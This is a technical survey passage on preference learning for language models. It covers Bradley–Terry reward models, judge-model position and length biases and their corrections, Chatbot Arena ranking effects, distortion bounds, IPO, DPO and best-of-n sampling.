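When a, b and c each make up a third of the data, the reward model scores a above b. When the data consist mostly of c, it scores b above a, although the judges are the same and 70% of them prefer a to b. This happens because most of the informative comparisons in the second dataset are against c, and b beats c more often than a does. Both fits still satisfy Proposition 2. For instance, against the policy that mostly writes c, a wins 60% of the time and b wins 72%, and the scores imply the same win rates.

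Theorem 2 shows that this dependence is general. If the best-fitting scores for a policy π give the wrong win rate for even one pair of responses, y and y', then fitting to some other policy that can produce the same responses gives different scores. To prove this, Munos and colleagues construct a policy that produces y' more often and halves the probability of every other response. The old scores give the right win rate for y against π but the wrong one against the new policy, which gives more weight to the comparison with y'. By Proposition 2, scores fitted to the new policy's data would give the right win rate, so they must differ from the old ones.

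This matters for developers who train in rounds, because a reward model fitted to the old policy's responses is no longer the best fit for the new policy's. Munos and colleagues argue that developers must then retrain the reward model from scratch, while they can keep a preference model and add data. The argument assumes ideal models. A real preference model also needs examples of any new kinds of responses the policy has started to write, so the advantage is probably smaller in practice.

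Proposition 2 also implies that the ideal reward model gives the exact rate at which a new policy beats the one that produced the data, provided the new policy writes only responses that the old one could have written. This holds whether or not the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. To get this rate, a developer has to convert pairs of scores into probabilities and average those, because comparing the policies' average scores can give a different ranking.

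### Judge models and their biases

A judge model is a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. Each comparison costs so little that we can run enough of them to make the sampling error negligible, but the judge's systematic errors remain. The best documented is a preference for whichever response comes first (or, in some models, second).

Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgments by judge models from four public datasets, each with 10 to 20 judges. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the response shown first more than 99% of the time, even though it was given the same pairs in both orders.

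A common correction for position bias is to ask the judge about every pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of going first, so two equally good responses come out at 50%, but it doesn't restore the judge's ability to tell good responses from bad ones. Suppose that a judge without position bias would prefer y to y' 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1, and that the bias multiplies the odds of the first response by 9. The judge then picks y with odds of 27 to 1 (96%) when it comes first and 1 to 3 (25%) when it comes second. The average is 61%, well below the unbiased 75%.

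Liu and colleagues show that, for closely matched responses, averaging the two orders multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D², where D is the difference between how often the judge picks the first and the second of two equally good responses. In the example, the judge picks the first one 90% of the time, so D is 0.8 and only 36% of the log-odds remains. On real data the loss was usually much smaller. Across 15 judges, averaging both orders kept a median of 93% of the sensitivity estimated after allowing for position, though it kept only 54% for Llama-4-Scout.

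Their own correction adds terms for position, length and the judge's model family to the Bradley–Terry formula, and gives each judge its own sensitivity to quality. The position term reduced the error in predicting unseen judgments by 14–23%. On MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 test prompts, adding this term moved GPT-4 from below claude-v1 to first place, in agreement with 1,689 human votes. The test was small, with six candidate models, and the corrected scores were only slightly better at predicting individual human votes. The simulations give stronger evidence of the danger of ignoring bias. Without the bias terms, 95% intervals contained the true value 55% of the time in the smallest samples and only 36% in the largest, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong number.

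Length bias is harder to correct than position bias. An evaluator can swap the order of two responses without changing anything else, but making a response longer also changes its content. If a judge tends to prefer longer responses, they may be better, or the judge may be biased towards length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases. Separating quality from a preference for a certain presentation requires an assumption or extra evidence, such as human labels. Among 15 judge models, the bias towards wordy responses was strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones, so evaluators have to test each judge for it.

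Human labels can also correct a judge model's win rate directly, without an explanation of its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two error rates. The sensitivity q₁ is the chance that the judge picks the target model's response when people preferred it. The specificity q₀ is the chance that the judge picks the opponent's response when people preferred that one. If the true win rate is θ, the judge will report on average

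p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ)

Take q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, so that the judge errs more often in the target model's favour. Two equally good models then come out at 60% to 40%. Solving the formula for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%. Dividing by 0.6 also increases any chance error by two thirds, and estimating q₀ and q₁ from a limited set of human labels adds more error.

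Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' responses, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the other 90% as the truth, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The judge's raw win rates differed from the human ones for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95–99% of the time, but their average half-widths were between 9 and 13 percentage points. Intervals that wide can confirm that GPT-4 beats LLaMA-13B, but they are little use for comparing two versions of the same model.

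The evaluator could instead have used the human labels to estimate the win rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge estimate has a smaller chance error than the human labels alone, assuming that the judge's judgments are free and unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, when the true win rate is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

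Disagreement among voters may explain part of the difficulty on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that some procedure has settled their disagreements, but a win rate is an average over people who disagree. If in every pair 70% of people prefer the same response, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random voter only 70% of the time and so fails the 85% test.

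Unlike several alternatives, the correction stays valid when the target model's true win rate differs between the labelled data and the new data, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those error rates can differ if the new model writes longer answers than the old one and the judge favours longer answers.

### Win rates on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards usually rank models by score instead of reporting every win rate. One reason is that many pairs of models have never been compared. In the Chatbot Arena data used in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models had been compared. A Bradley–Terry fit estimates the win rates for the remaining pairs from each model's results against other models.

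Chatbot Arena fits one score per model to all the votes, and other sites have copied the method. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, describes it as a logistic regression that codes the model shown first as +1, the model shown second as −1 and all others as 0. Because the regression cannot represent ties, the site duplicates every vote and counts half of the tied ones as wins for each side. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that the scores depend on the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, and become less reliable when the comparisons are biased or when groups of models are rarely compared with each other.

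Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured one such failure on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They sorted pairs of models by how closely related they were, and added a multiplier k to the usual formula so that the log-odds of one model beating another became

k · (difference in scores)

with k = 1 for unrelated models. A larger k means that votes between two models are more one-sided than their scores imply. The estimate was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Applied to real win rates, a multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

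Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 head-to-head votes, not counting ties. Their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. With that many head-to-head votes, the sampling error in the 64.7% figure is only about one percentage point.

Choice theorists predicted this effect decades ago. Near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more consistently. Bakshi and colleagues could compare the answers in two datasets. In the newer one, models whose answers had more similar wording also had more one-sided votes, which fits this explanation. But voters who differ in what they value could produce a similar pattern, and Arena data can't distinguish the two explanations.

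The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half-wins, as Chatbot Arena does, the multiplier for versions of one model fell from 1.37 to 1.19. Versions of one model tie in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. A newer dataset with 135,634 votes on 53 models gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differ from 1 by more than chance would explain, but each is imprecise because there are so few votes.

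They also tested a correction with four to six extra parameters. On unseen votes, plain scores made the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved this error. Most of its overall improvement in predicting votes came from handling ties better, and the order of the leaderboard barely changed. When they kept the parameters fixed and applied them to newly released models, the gain in head-to-head odds was too small to confirm. A lab that wants to know whether a new version of its model beats the old one can avoid the problem by collecting votes between the two.

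## Where win rate and expected reward disagree

A developer can rank policies by win rate or by expected reward. The two rankings usually agree, but they can differ even when the Bradley–Terry model describes every choice perfectly. Which measure the developer uses can therefore affect which policy training produces.

### When the two measures agree

Suppose every response has a Bradley–Terry score and the developer can choose any policy. Always giving the top-scoring response then maximizes both expected reward and win rate. A higher score raises a response's chance of beating any rival, so the top-scoring response has the highest win rate against any opponent. No mixture of responses does better, because the win rate is linear in the policy's probabilities.

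Only the order of the scores matters in this case. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that, when maximizing expected reward without a KL penalty, two utility functions that rank the responses in the same order have the same best policies.

The measures also tend to agree about imperfect policies when the scores are close together. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, with a slope of 1/4, so for small differences

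P(π ≻ π') ≈ 1/2 + (expected reward of π − expected reward of π') / 4

In the sleep example, training raised the expected reward by 0.57, so this formula predicts a win rate of 64% against the starting policy. The exact figure is 62%. For larger differences the curve flattens, because the win rate cannot exceed 100%. Beyond some point, a higher score still raises the expected reward but adds almost nothing to the win rate.

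### Restricted policies

Munos and colleagues show this disagreement with three responses, y1, y2 and y3, whose scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. If any policy is allowed, always giving y2 is best by both win rate and expected reward. Suppose instead that a policy must give y1 exactly twice the probability of y2, but can give y3 any probability.

Among these policies, the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0) has the highest expected reward, (log 9)/3 ≈ 0.73. Always giving y3 earns log 2 ≈ 0.69. But judges prefer y3 to y1 with probability 2/3 and y3 to y2 with probability 2/11, so y3 beats the mixture with probability

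2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99

or about 50.5%. Every other permitted policy is a blend of y3 and this mixture, so always giving y3 beats all of them.

The mixture has a high average because y2 scores far above the others. Expected reward counts the full size of that lead, while the win rate counts at most one win per comparison. The margin in this example is tiny, but larger score differences widen it. If the scores were 0, log 1000 and log 9, the mixture would still have the higher expected reward (2.30 against 2.20) but would lose 60% of its comparisons with y3.

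A KL penalty can have the same effect as such a rule, which no developer would impose directly. Munos and colleagues describe a policy that first chooses how much probability to give y3, then how to split the rest between y1 and y2. A heavy penalty in the second step for departing from a reference split of 2/3 for y1 and 1/3 for y2 keeps y1 about twice as likely as y2.

The usual KL penalty covers the whole distribution, so it also discourages moving probability to y3. Win rate and expected reward can still disagree under this penalty, because it makes the policy keep a mixture of responses and the two measures score mixtures differently. In the sleep example, training on expected reward with β = 1 gave A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 42% and 8%. A policy with probabilities of about 51%, 40% and 9% is equally far from the reference policy. It has a slightly lower expected reward but beats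 the first policy about 50.02% of the time. That advantage is too small for any realistic evaluation to detect, so a KL penalty doesn't guarantee a disagreement large enough to matter.

Real models are also restricted because they use the same parameters for every prompt, so training that improves the model on some prompts can make it worse on others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 test examples through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. A developer who counts improvements may judge such a result differently from one who measures their size.

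### Cycles between policies with fixed scores

Munos and colleagues adapt a classic puzzle about dice to show that win rates may not rank policies at all. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and every judge prefers the larger number. Three policies each draw one of three numbers with equal probability:

- π₁ draws 2, 4 or 9
- π₂ draws 1, 6 or 8
- π₃ draws 3, 5 or 7

Drawing one reward each from π₁ and π₂ gives nine equally likely pairs. The 2 and the 4 each beat only the 1, and the 9 beats all three numbers, so π₁ wins with probability 5/9. By the same count, π₂ beats π₃ and π₃ beats π₁, each with probability 5/9. All three policies have the same expected reward, 5.

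Everyone in this example agrees about every pair, though differences between people's preferences can also produce cycles. The cycle remains when judges sometimes make mistakes. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model with the numbers as scores, π₁ beats π₂ 50.3% of the time, and the other two win rates are 53.0%.

A developer who replaces a model whenever a new one beats it could therefore switch from π₂ to π₁, then to π₃, and then back to π₂, with a win each time. This can't happen with expected reward, because it ranks models by a single number. The cycle also disappears if the developer may use any policy, since a policy that always gives 9 beats all three.

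But the ranking by expected reward depends on the exact scores. If the 9 were a 12, π₁ would have a mean of 6 and come first. The win rates would stay the same, because no judge would choose differently in any comparison. When judges always pick the higher score, a developer can't learn from their choices whether 9 or 12 is right.

### Strength of preference

Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 10, and another gives a response that scores 11 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If judges always pick the higher score, the second policy wins 60% of the comparisons, so it has the higher win rate. But its average score is only 6.6, so the first policy has the higher expected reward. The two measures disagree because win rate does not reflect that the second policy wins by 1 point and loses by 10.

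The result depends on how reliably judges notice the difference between 10 and 11. Under the Bradley–Terry model with these scores, they pick the 11 only 73% of the time, so the second policy's win rate falls to 44% and the two measures agree. Judges' choices give some information about the size of the difference, because judges sometimes pick the worse of two responses when the scores are close but hardly ever when they are far apart. If all the scores were twice as large, judges would pick the better response 88% of the time, and the second policy would win 53% of its comparisons, so the measures would disagree again.

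Whitfill and Slocum argue that choices between responses often don't reveal enough to identify the preferred model. In their example, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B is better by 0.2 units on each of two others. B wins on two prompts out of three, although A is far more valuable. They prove that no algorithm given only choices between responses, however many, can find the most preferred model in every case. The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so it doesn't rely on disagreement between people. Two developers may rank every pair of responses the same way and still weigh the prompts differently.

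Whitfill and Slocum dispute the usual claim that the Bradley–Terry model recovers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each response. They point out that nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both preference rates are close to 100%, so the model assigns the two improvements equal importance. Collecting more choices wouldn't help, because nearly everyone would choose the same way again.

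One proposal is to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response. Five annotators gave such prices for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In one pair with a high price, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error code. In a pair with a low price, both responses defined "nuclear family" accurately and the preferred one was more formal.

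A model trained on these prices predicted unseen ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices with DPO. This suggests that Bradley–Terry scores are a poor guide to what people say they would pay. The result doesn't show that prices are the right scale, because the test used prices, which only the first model was trained on. The annotators also paid nothing, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same at every price.

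### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility a training method can lose by seeing only comparisons. In their setup, each user gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and users may disagree. Each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing y over y' with probability

1 / (1 + e^−κ(u(y) − u(y')))

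where κ sets how reliably users pick the response they like better. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is a worst case over all possible groups of users, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what was possible.

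If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

when the number of responses is large.

| κ | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse, because they reveal which response a user likes better but less and less about by how much.

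To prove the bound, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which either response is equally likely to win any comparison. For example, with κ = 4.6, suppose 2.3% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 97.7% give the special response 0 and everything else 0.01. The small group picks the special response 99% of the time, and the large group rejects it 51.1% of the time. These effects cancel, so the special response beats every other exactly half the time, even though its average utility is 0.023 and the others' is 0.0098. A method that sees only the comparisons has to guess which response is special, and with thousands of responses it will almost certainly guess wrong. The absolute loss is small, 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but distortion is a ratio, so it makes losses look large when all the average utilities are low.

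Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats, achieves this bound exactly. The proof uses the fact that the logistic function lies between two straight lines. For any two utilities between 0 and 1,

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ κ · (u(y)/4 − ℓ · u(y'))

where 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function at zero and ℓ is the slope of the line from its midpoint to its value at κ. With κ = 4.6, ℓ is about 0.107. Both sides can be averaged over users and responses. Let y come from the Nash policy and y' from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy doesn't lose to any permitted policy, so the left side is at least zero on average. Its average utility divided by 4 is therefore at least ℓ times the best possible one, which gives a distortion of at most 1/(4ℓ) ≈ 2.34. Gölz and colleagues call this a reasonable worst-case guarantee, though it means that users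 could get as little as 43% of the achievable utility.

Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on the KL divergence, its distortion can be as high as about κ when κ is large, twice the figure for Nash learning. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with κ. For example, take κ = 4.6 again and three responses, X, Y and Z:

| | Utility for 4% of users | Utility for 96% of users | Average |
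|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |

Suppose the reference policy produces X and Y about half the time each and Z almost never, and the KL limit keeps Z rare. Suppose also that the training data nearly always compare X and Y with Z rather than with each other. Y beats Z 4.9% of the time and X beats Z 4.6% of the time, so the reward model scores Y slightly above X, and RLHF moves nearly all the probability to Y. Yet users prefer X to Y in 70% of direct comparisons, and X has five times the average utility of Y. Here the win rate is a better guide to welfare than the learned reward, although only the reward is meant to measure preference strength.

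This failure depends on the reward model's training data looking very different from the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform under a KL limit when the reference policy produces the data. Their verdict on RLHF is also in dispute, since *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a later paper subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

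The same analysis applies to chatbot leaderboards. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked chatbot could be much less useful on average than another on the leaderboard, and that the gap could be unbounded under some ways of choosing which chatbots to compare. They single out Chatbot Arena's practice of showing new and highly ranked models more often.

Earlier research on voting was more pessimistic because it assumed that people always pick the option they like better. Under that assumption, distortion grows with the number of options, which is enormous for a language model. The bounds of Gölz and colleagues depend on κ instead. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that utility is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features. Its bounds depend on the number of features, and adding a duplicate response doesn't weaken them.

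Measured losses are much smaller than the worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. Because they assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, the theoretical bound on distortion is infinite. They measured distortion for six overlapping groups, such as age groups and coffee experts, against the best single policy for each group. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning. One of the six groups was the whole population, so the population's average distortion was at most 1.28.

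Their method, which gives different groups different mixtures, reduced the figure to 1.08. Picking coffees uniformly at random gave 1.12, better than Nash learning, because training on the whole population had raised average welfare while lowering it for several groups. The choice of groups depended partly on judgement, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's possible responses.

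### Arguments for each measure

The main argument for expected reward is that a developer should care about average welfare. *The Sign Estimator* cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individual and social preferences over uncertain outcomes both follow expected utility, that social preferences treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must maximise the sum of individual utilities.

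This supports averaging people's real utilities, but it doesn't show that Bradley–Terry scores measure them. Adding utilities across people also requires a common scale, which choices don't provide. Gölz and colleagues cite a result by Wang and others that comparisons don't determine the best policy if the curve linking scores to choices is unknown. They show that disagreement between users can leave the best policy undetermined even when the curve is known.

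Supporters of win rates point out that win rates need no such curve. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, also object that a single score per response can't represent general preferences, and the a/b/c table was one such case. But this doesn't settle the examples of restricted policies or dice, where every response has a valid score. There the question is whether to measure how often a policy does better or by how much. Counting every win equally is also an assumption about scale, and a bad one when some losses are dangerous.

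Collecting two or more comparisons from each user could help. The lower bound of Gölz and colleagues then no longer covers every method, because a method could look for patterns in one person's choices. The bound still covers any method that, when one response loses to all the others, chooses that response no more often than uniform random choice would. In their construction, the response with the highest average utility narrowly loses to every other response, so a method can do better than the bound only by choosing that response more often than uniform random choice would.

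## Training a model to beat a fixed policy

A win rate can be a training objective as well as a measurement. The simplest approach is to choose one opponent and keep it fixed. The usual choice is the reference policy μ, because the developer wants a model that is better than the one training started from. For each prompt, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

P(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ)

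where τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β did for expected reward.

### The best policy against a fixed opponent

This is the standard RLHF objective with P(y ≻ μ) in place of the score, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, and its solution has the same form:

π*(y) = μ(y) · e^(P(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Written as a single sum, the objective is

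τ · Σ π(y) · log( μ(y) · e^(P(y ≻ μ)/τ) / π(y) )

The numerator inside the logarithm equals Z · π*(y), so the whole expression is

τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

In the earlier a/b/c example, judges prefer a to b 70% of the time, a to c 60% and b to c 80%. Let μ give each response with probability 1/3, and let τ = 0.1.

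| | Win rate against μ | Multiplier, relative to a | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60.0% | 1 | 62% |
| b | 53.3% | 0.51 | 32% |
| c | 36.7% | 0.10 | 6% |

The best policy wins 56.5% of comparisons against μ, with a KL divergence of 0.27 and a net value of 0.54. Always giving *a* achieves the highest possible win rate, 60%, but its KL divergence is log 3, about 1.10, which reduces its net value to 0.49. Not training at all gives a higher net value, 0.50.

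Suitable values of τ are smaller for win rates than for Bradley–Terry scores. Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so training cannot change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of e^(1/τ). With τ = 1, the best policy in this example would win only 50.9% of the time.

### Identity Preference Optimization

A developer could estimate P(y ≻ μ) with a preference model and then run reinforcement learning, but both steps take substantial resources. Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains directly on labelled pairs. It is called "identity" because the objective uses the win probability without transforming it.

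For each pair, let y_w be the response the judge preferred and y_l the other one. IPO looks at how far training has raised the log-odds of the winner relative to the loser:

h = log( π(y_w) / μ(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / μ(y_l) )

and minimises (h − 1/(2τ))². The loss therefore asks for a fixed increase, which is 5 when τ = 0.1, and it penalises overshooting as much as undershooting.

Averaging this loss over the data brings in win rates, though the loss itself contains none. Write g(y) for log( π(y) / μ(y) ). When a is compared with b, the target for g(a) − g(b) is +5 in the 70% of cases where a wins and −5 in the other 30%, an average of 2. By the same calculation, the average target is 1 for a against c and 3 for b against c. No values of g satisfy all three, because targets of 2 and 3 would put a ahead of c by 5 rather than 1. Minimizing the squared loss makes each response's g, measured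 from the average, equal to the mean of its targets against responses drawn from μ (counting 0 for a response compared with itself). For a this is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, for b it is 1/3, and for c it is −4/3.

In general, this mean is

(P(y ≻ μ) − 1/2) / τ

so g(y) equals P(y ≻ μ)/τ plus a constant, and π is the best policy from the table. Judges' preferences don't have to fit any set of scores for this to work.

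The argument requires the developer to draw both responses in each pair independently from the opponent policy, because the calculation averages each response's results over that policy. The opponent must also be able to produce every response that the reference policy can. Azar and colleagues show why with an example of three responses, a uniform reference policy and training data that never include the third response. The data then determine the ratio between the first two probabilities, but the third can take any value, so infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

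If the pairs come from some other policy, IPO trains the model to beat that policy instead. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the objective more generally, with one policy as the opponent and another in the KL penalty. For example, suppose the reference policy is still uniform, but the pairs come from a policy that produces a, b and c 10%, 10% and 80% of the time. With τ = 0.1, IPO then produces b 73% of the time and a only 22%. This model beats the policy that generated the data 68% of the time, but it beats the reference policy only 53.9% of the time, less than the 56.5% it could have achieved at a lower KL divergence.

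Public datasets often don't meet these conditions. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out that the responses in UltraFeedback come from several models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't see. Its pairs also aren't independent draws, because each pair includes the prompt's top-rated response. A developer can still run IPO on such data, but the result is no longer the best policy against μ.

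*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability, because IPO's target is a fixed shift from the reference policy. With τ = 0.1, the shift multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 148. If the reference policy was 200 times more likely to write the rejected response, the trained model is still more likely to write it. This is a reason not to judge IPO by how often the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. It isn't clearly a fault, because the KL penalty is meant to preserve some of the reference policy's behavior.

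### What DPO optimises instead

Azar and colleagues put IPO and DPO into one family. Each method maximises the average of an increasing function of P(y ≻ y'), with y' drawn from the opponent, minus the KL penalty. IPO uses the probability unchanged. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO uses the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which equal the difference in scores r(y) − r(y'). Their average over y' is r(y) minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective. If the model doesn't hold, DPO still finds the policy that RLHF would find with the best-fitting scores, as long as those scores are finite.

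DPO can therefore also count as a method for beating a fixed policy, but it measures each win in log-odds. Using log-odds makes little difference when preferences are moderate. On evenly sampled pairs from the a/b/c example, the best-fitting scores are 0.99, 0.71 and 0. DPO with a penalty of 0.4 then gives probabilities of about 63%, 31% and 5%, almost the same as IPO with τ = 0.1.

The two methods differ greatly when one response is almost certain to win. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90% does. Under IPO, the first change counts as 0.9 percentage points and the second as 40.

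The extreme case is a pair that judges always decide the same way. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and every judge prefers y1. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit this best are infinitely far apart. DPO therefore moves all the probability to y1 whatever the value of τ, and the KL penalty has no effect. Under IPO, y1 wins 75% of comparisons against μ and y2 wins 25%, so the best policy gives y1 with probability

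1 / (1 + e^(−1/(2τ)))

This is 62% when τ = 1 and 99.3% when τ = 0.1. The developer can still choose how far the model moves.

Unanimous pairs are common in practice because each pair gets so few votes. If 80% of people prefer y1, three judges will all choose it 51% of the time, and with a single judge every pair is unanimous. Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three pairs with one vote each, which together ranked three responses in order. DPO converged to always giving the top response at every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

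A second experiment is less convincing. With four responses and τ = 0.1, Azar and colleagues report that IPO chose y4, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO chose y1, which beats y2 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to y1's 99% win rate over y2. But when all pairs are sampled equally often, DPO's best-fitting scores rank responses by their average win rate, which is 69% for y4 and 50% for y1, counting 50% for each response against itself. DPO's objective therefore also favours y4, and the reported choice probably comes from the sampled pairs or the optimisation.

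These tests had three or four possible responses and no language model. In a language model, similar pairs with conflicting labels share the same parameters, which limits how far the model can follow any one vote. Over-optimisation is still a known problem, and Barla and colleagues describe how DPO's loss can keep improving while response quality stalls or falls below the initial model's. To address this, they keep a DPO-style loss but train several models on separate parts of the data, then favour responses to which all of them assign high probability. They report consistent gains over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

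### Best-of-n sampling as a policy

A developer can also beat μ without training anything. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from μ and returns the one that a reward model ranks highest. This defines a new policy, although no network stores its probabilities.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive those probabilities. Let F(y) be the chance that one draw from μ ranks no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it ranks strictly lower. All n draws rank no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, so best-of-n returns y with probability

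F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

In the sleep example, the starting policy gives A 20% of the time, B 50%, and C, the worst answer, 30%. Best-of-4 returns C only when all four draws are C, which happens about 1% of the time (0.3⁴). It returns B 40% of the time and A 59%.

If all judges agree on one ranking and no two draws are ever the same, best-of-n, which picks the best of n draws from μ, beats one more draw from μ with probability n/(n + 1). All n + 1 responses come from the same policy, so the extra one is the best of them with probability 1/(n + 1).

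To find the KL divergence, let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n makes a response at position u more likely by a factor of n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns. Their average value of log u is −1/n, so the result is

log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, the win rate is 80% and the KL divergence is 0.64.

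### How close best-of-n is to the best trade-off

In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) calculate the highest win rate a policy could achieve at the same KL divergence. Here a response's win rate against μ is its position u, so the best policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(u/τ) and rescales. The table uses their formulas, with τ chosen so that both policies have the same KL divergence.

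| n | KL divergence | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, at just under one percentage point. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal for this trade-off. Best-of-n also needs no estimate of the KL divergence, which is hard to measure for long texts.

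The formulas describe an ideal case in which judges agree. Disagreement among real judges limits the win rate. In the a/b/c example, best-of-4 wins 58.5% of comparisons against μ, because even the best response wins only 60%.

Beirami and colleagues show that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, although many researchers had treated the formula as exact. Similarly, n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. With two equally likely responses, best-of-10 almost always returns the better one. Its KL divergence is 0.69, about half the 1.40 that the formula gives, and its win rate is 75%, counting identical responses as half a win, against 91% from the formula. The formulas are accurate when repeated draws are unlikely, which is reasonable to assume for a long essay but not for a yes-or-no question. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the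 formula for the KL divergence is off by at most about 0.0001 for n = 8.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n requires n responses for every answer the user sees. To avoid this, Gui and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-n, a method they call BoNBoN. For each training prompt, they draw n responses from μ and keep the best and the worst. One part of the loss raises the probability of the best response, and the other is the IPO loss on the best and worst responses. The IPO target depends only on n, so there is no τ to tune.

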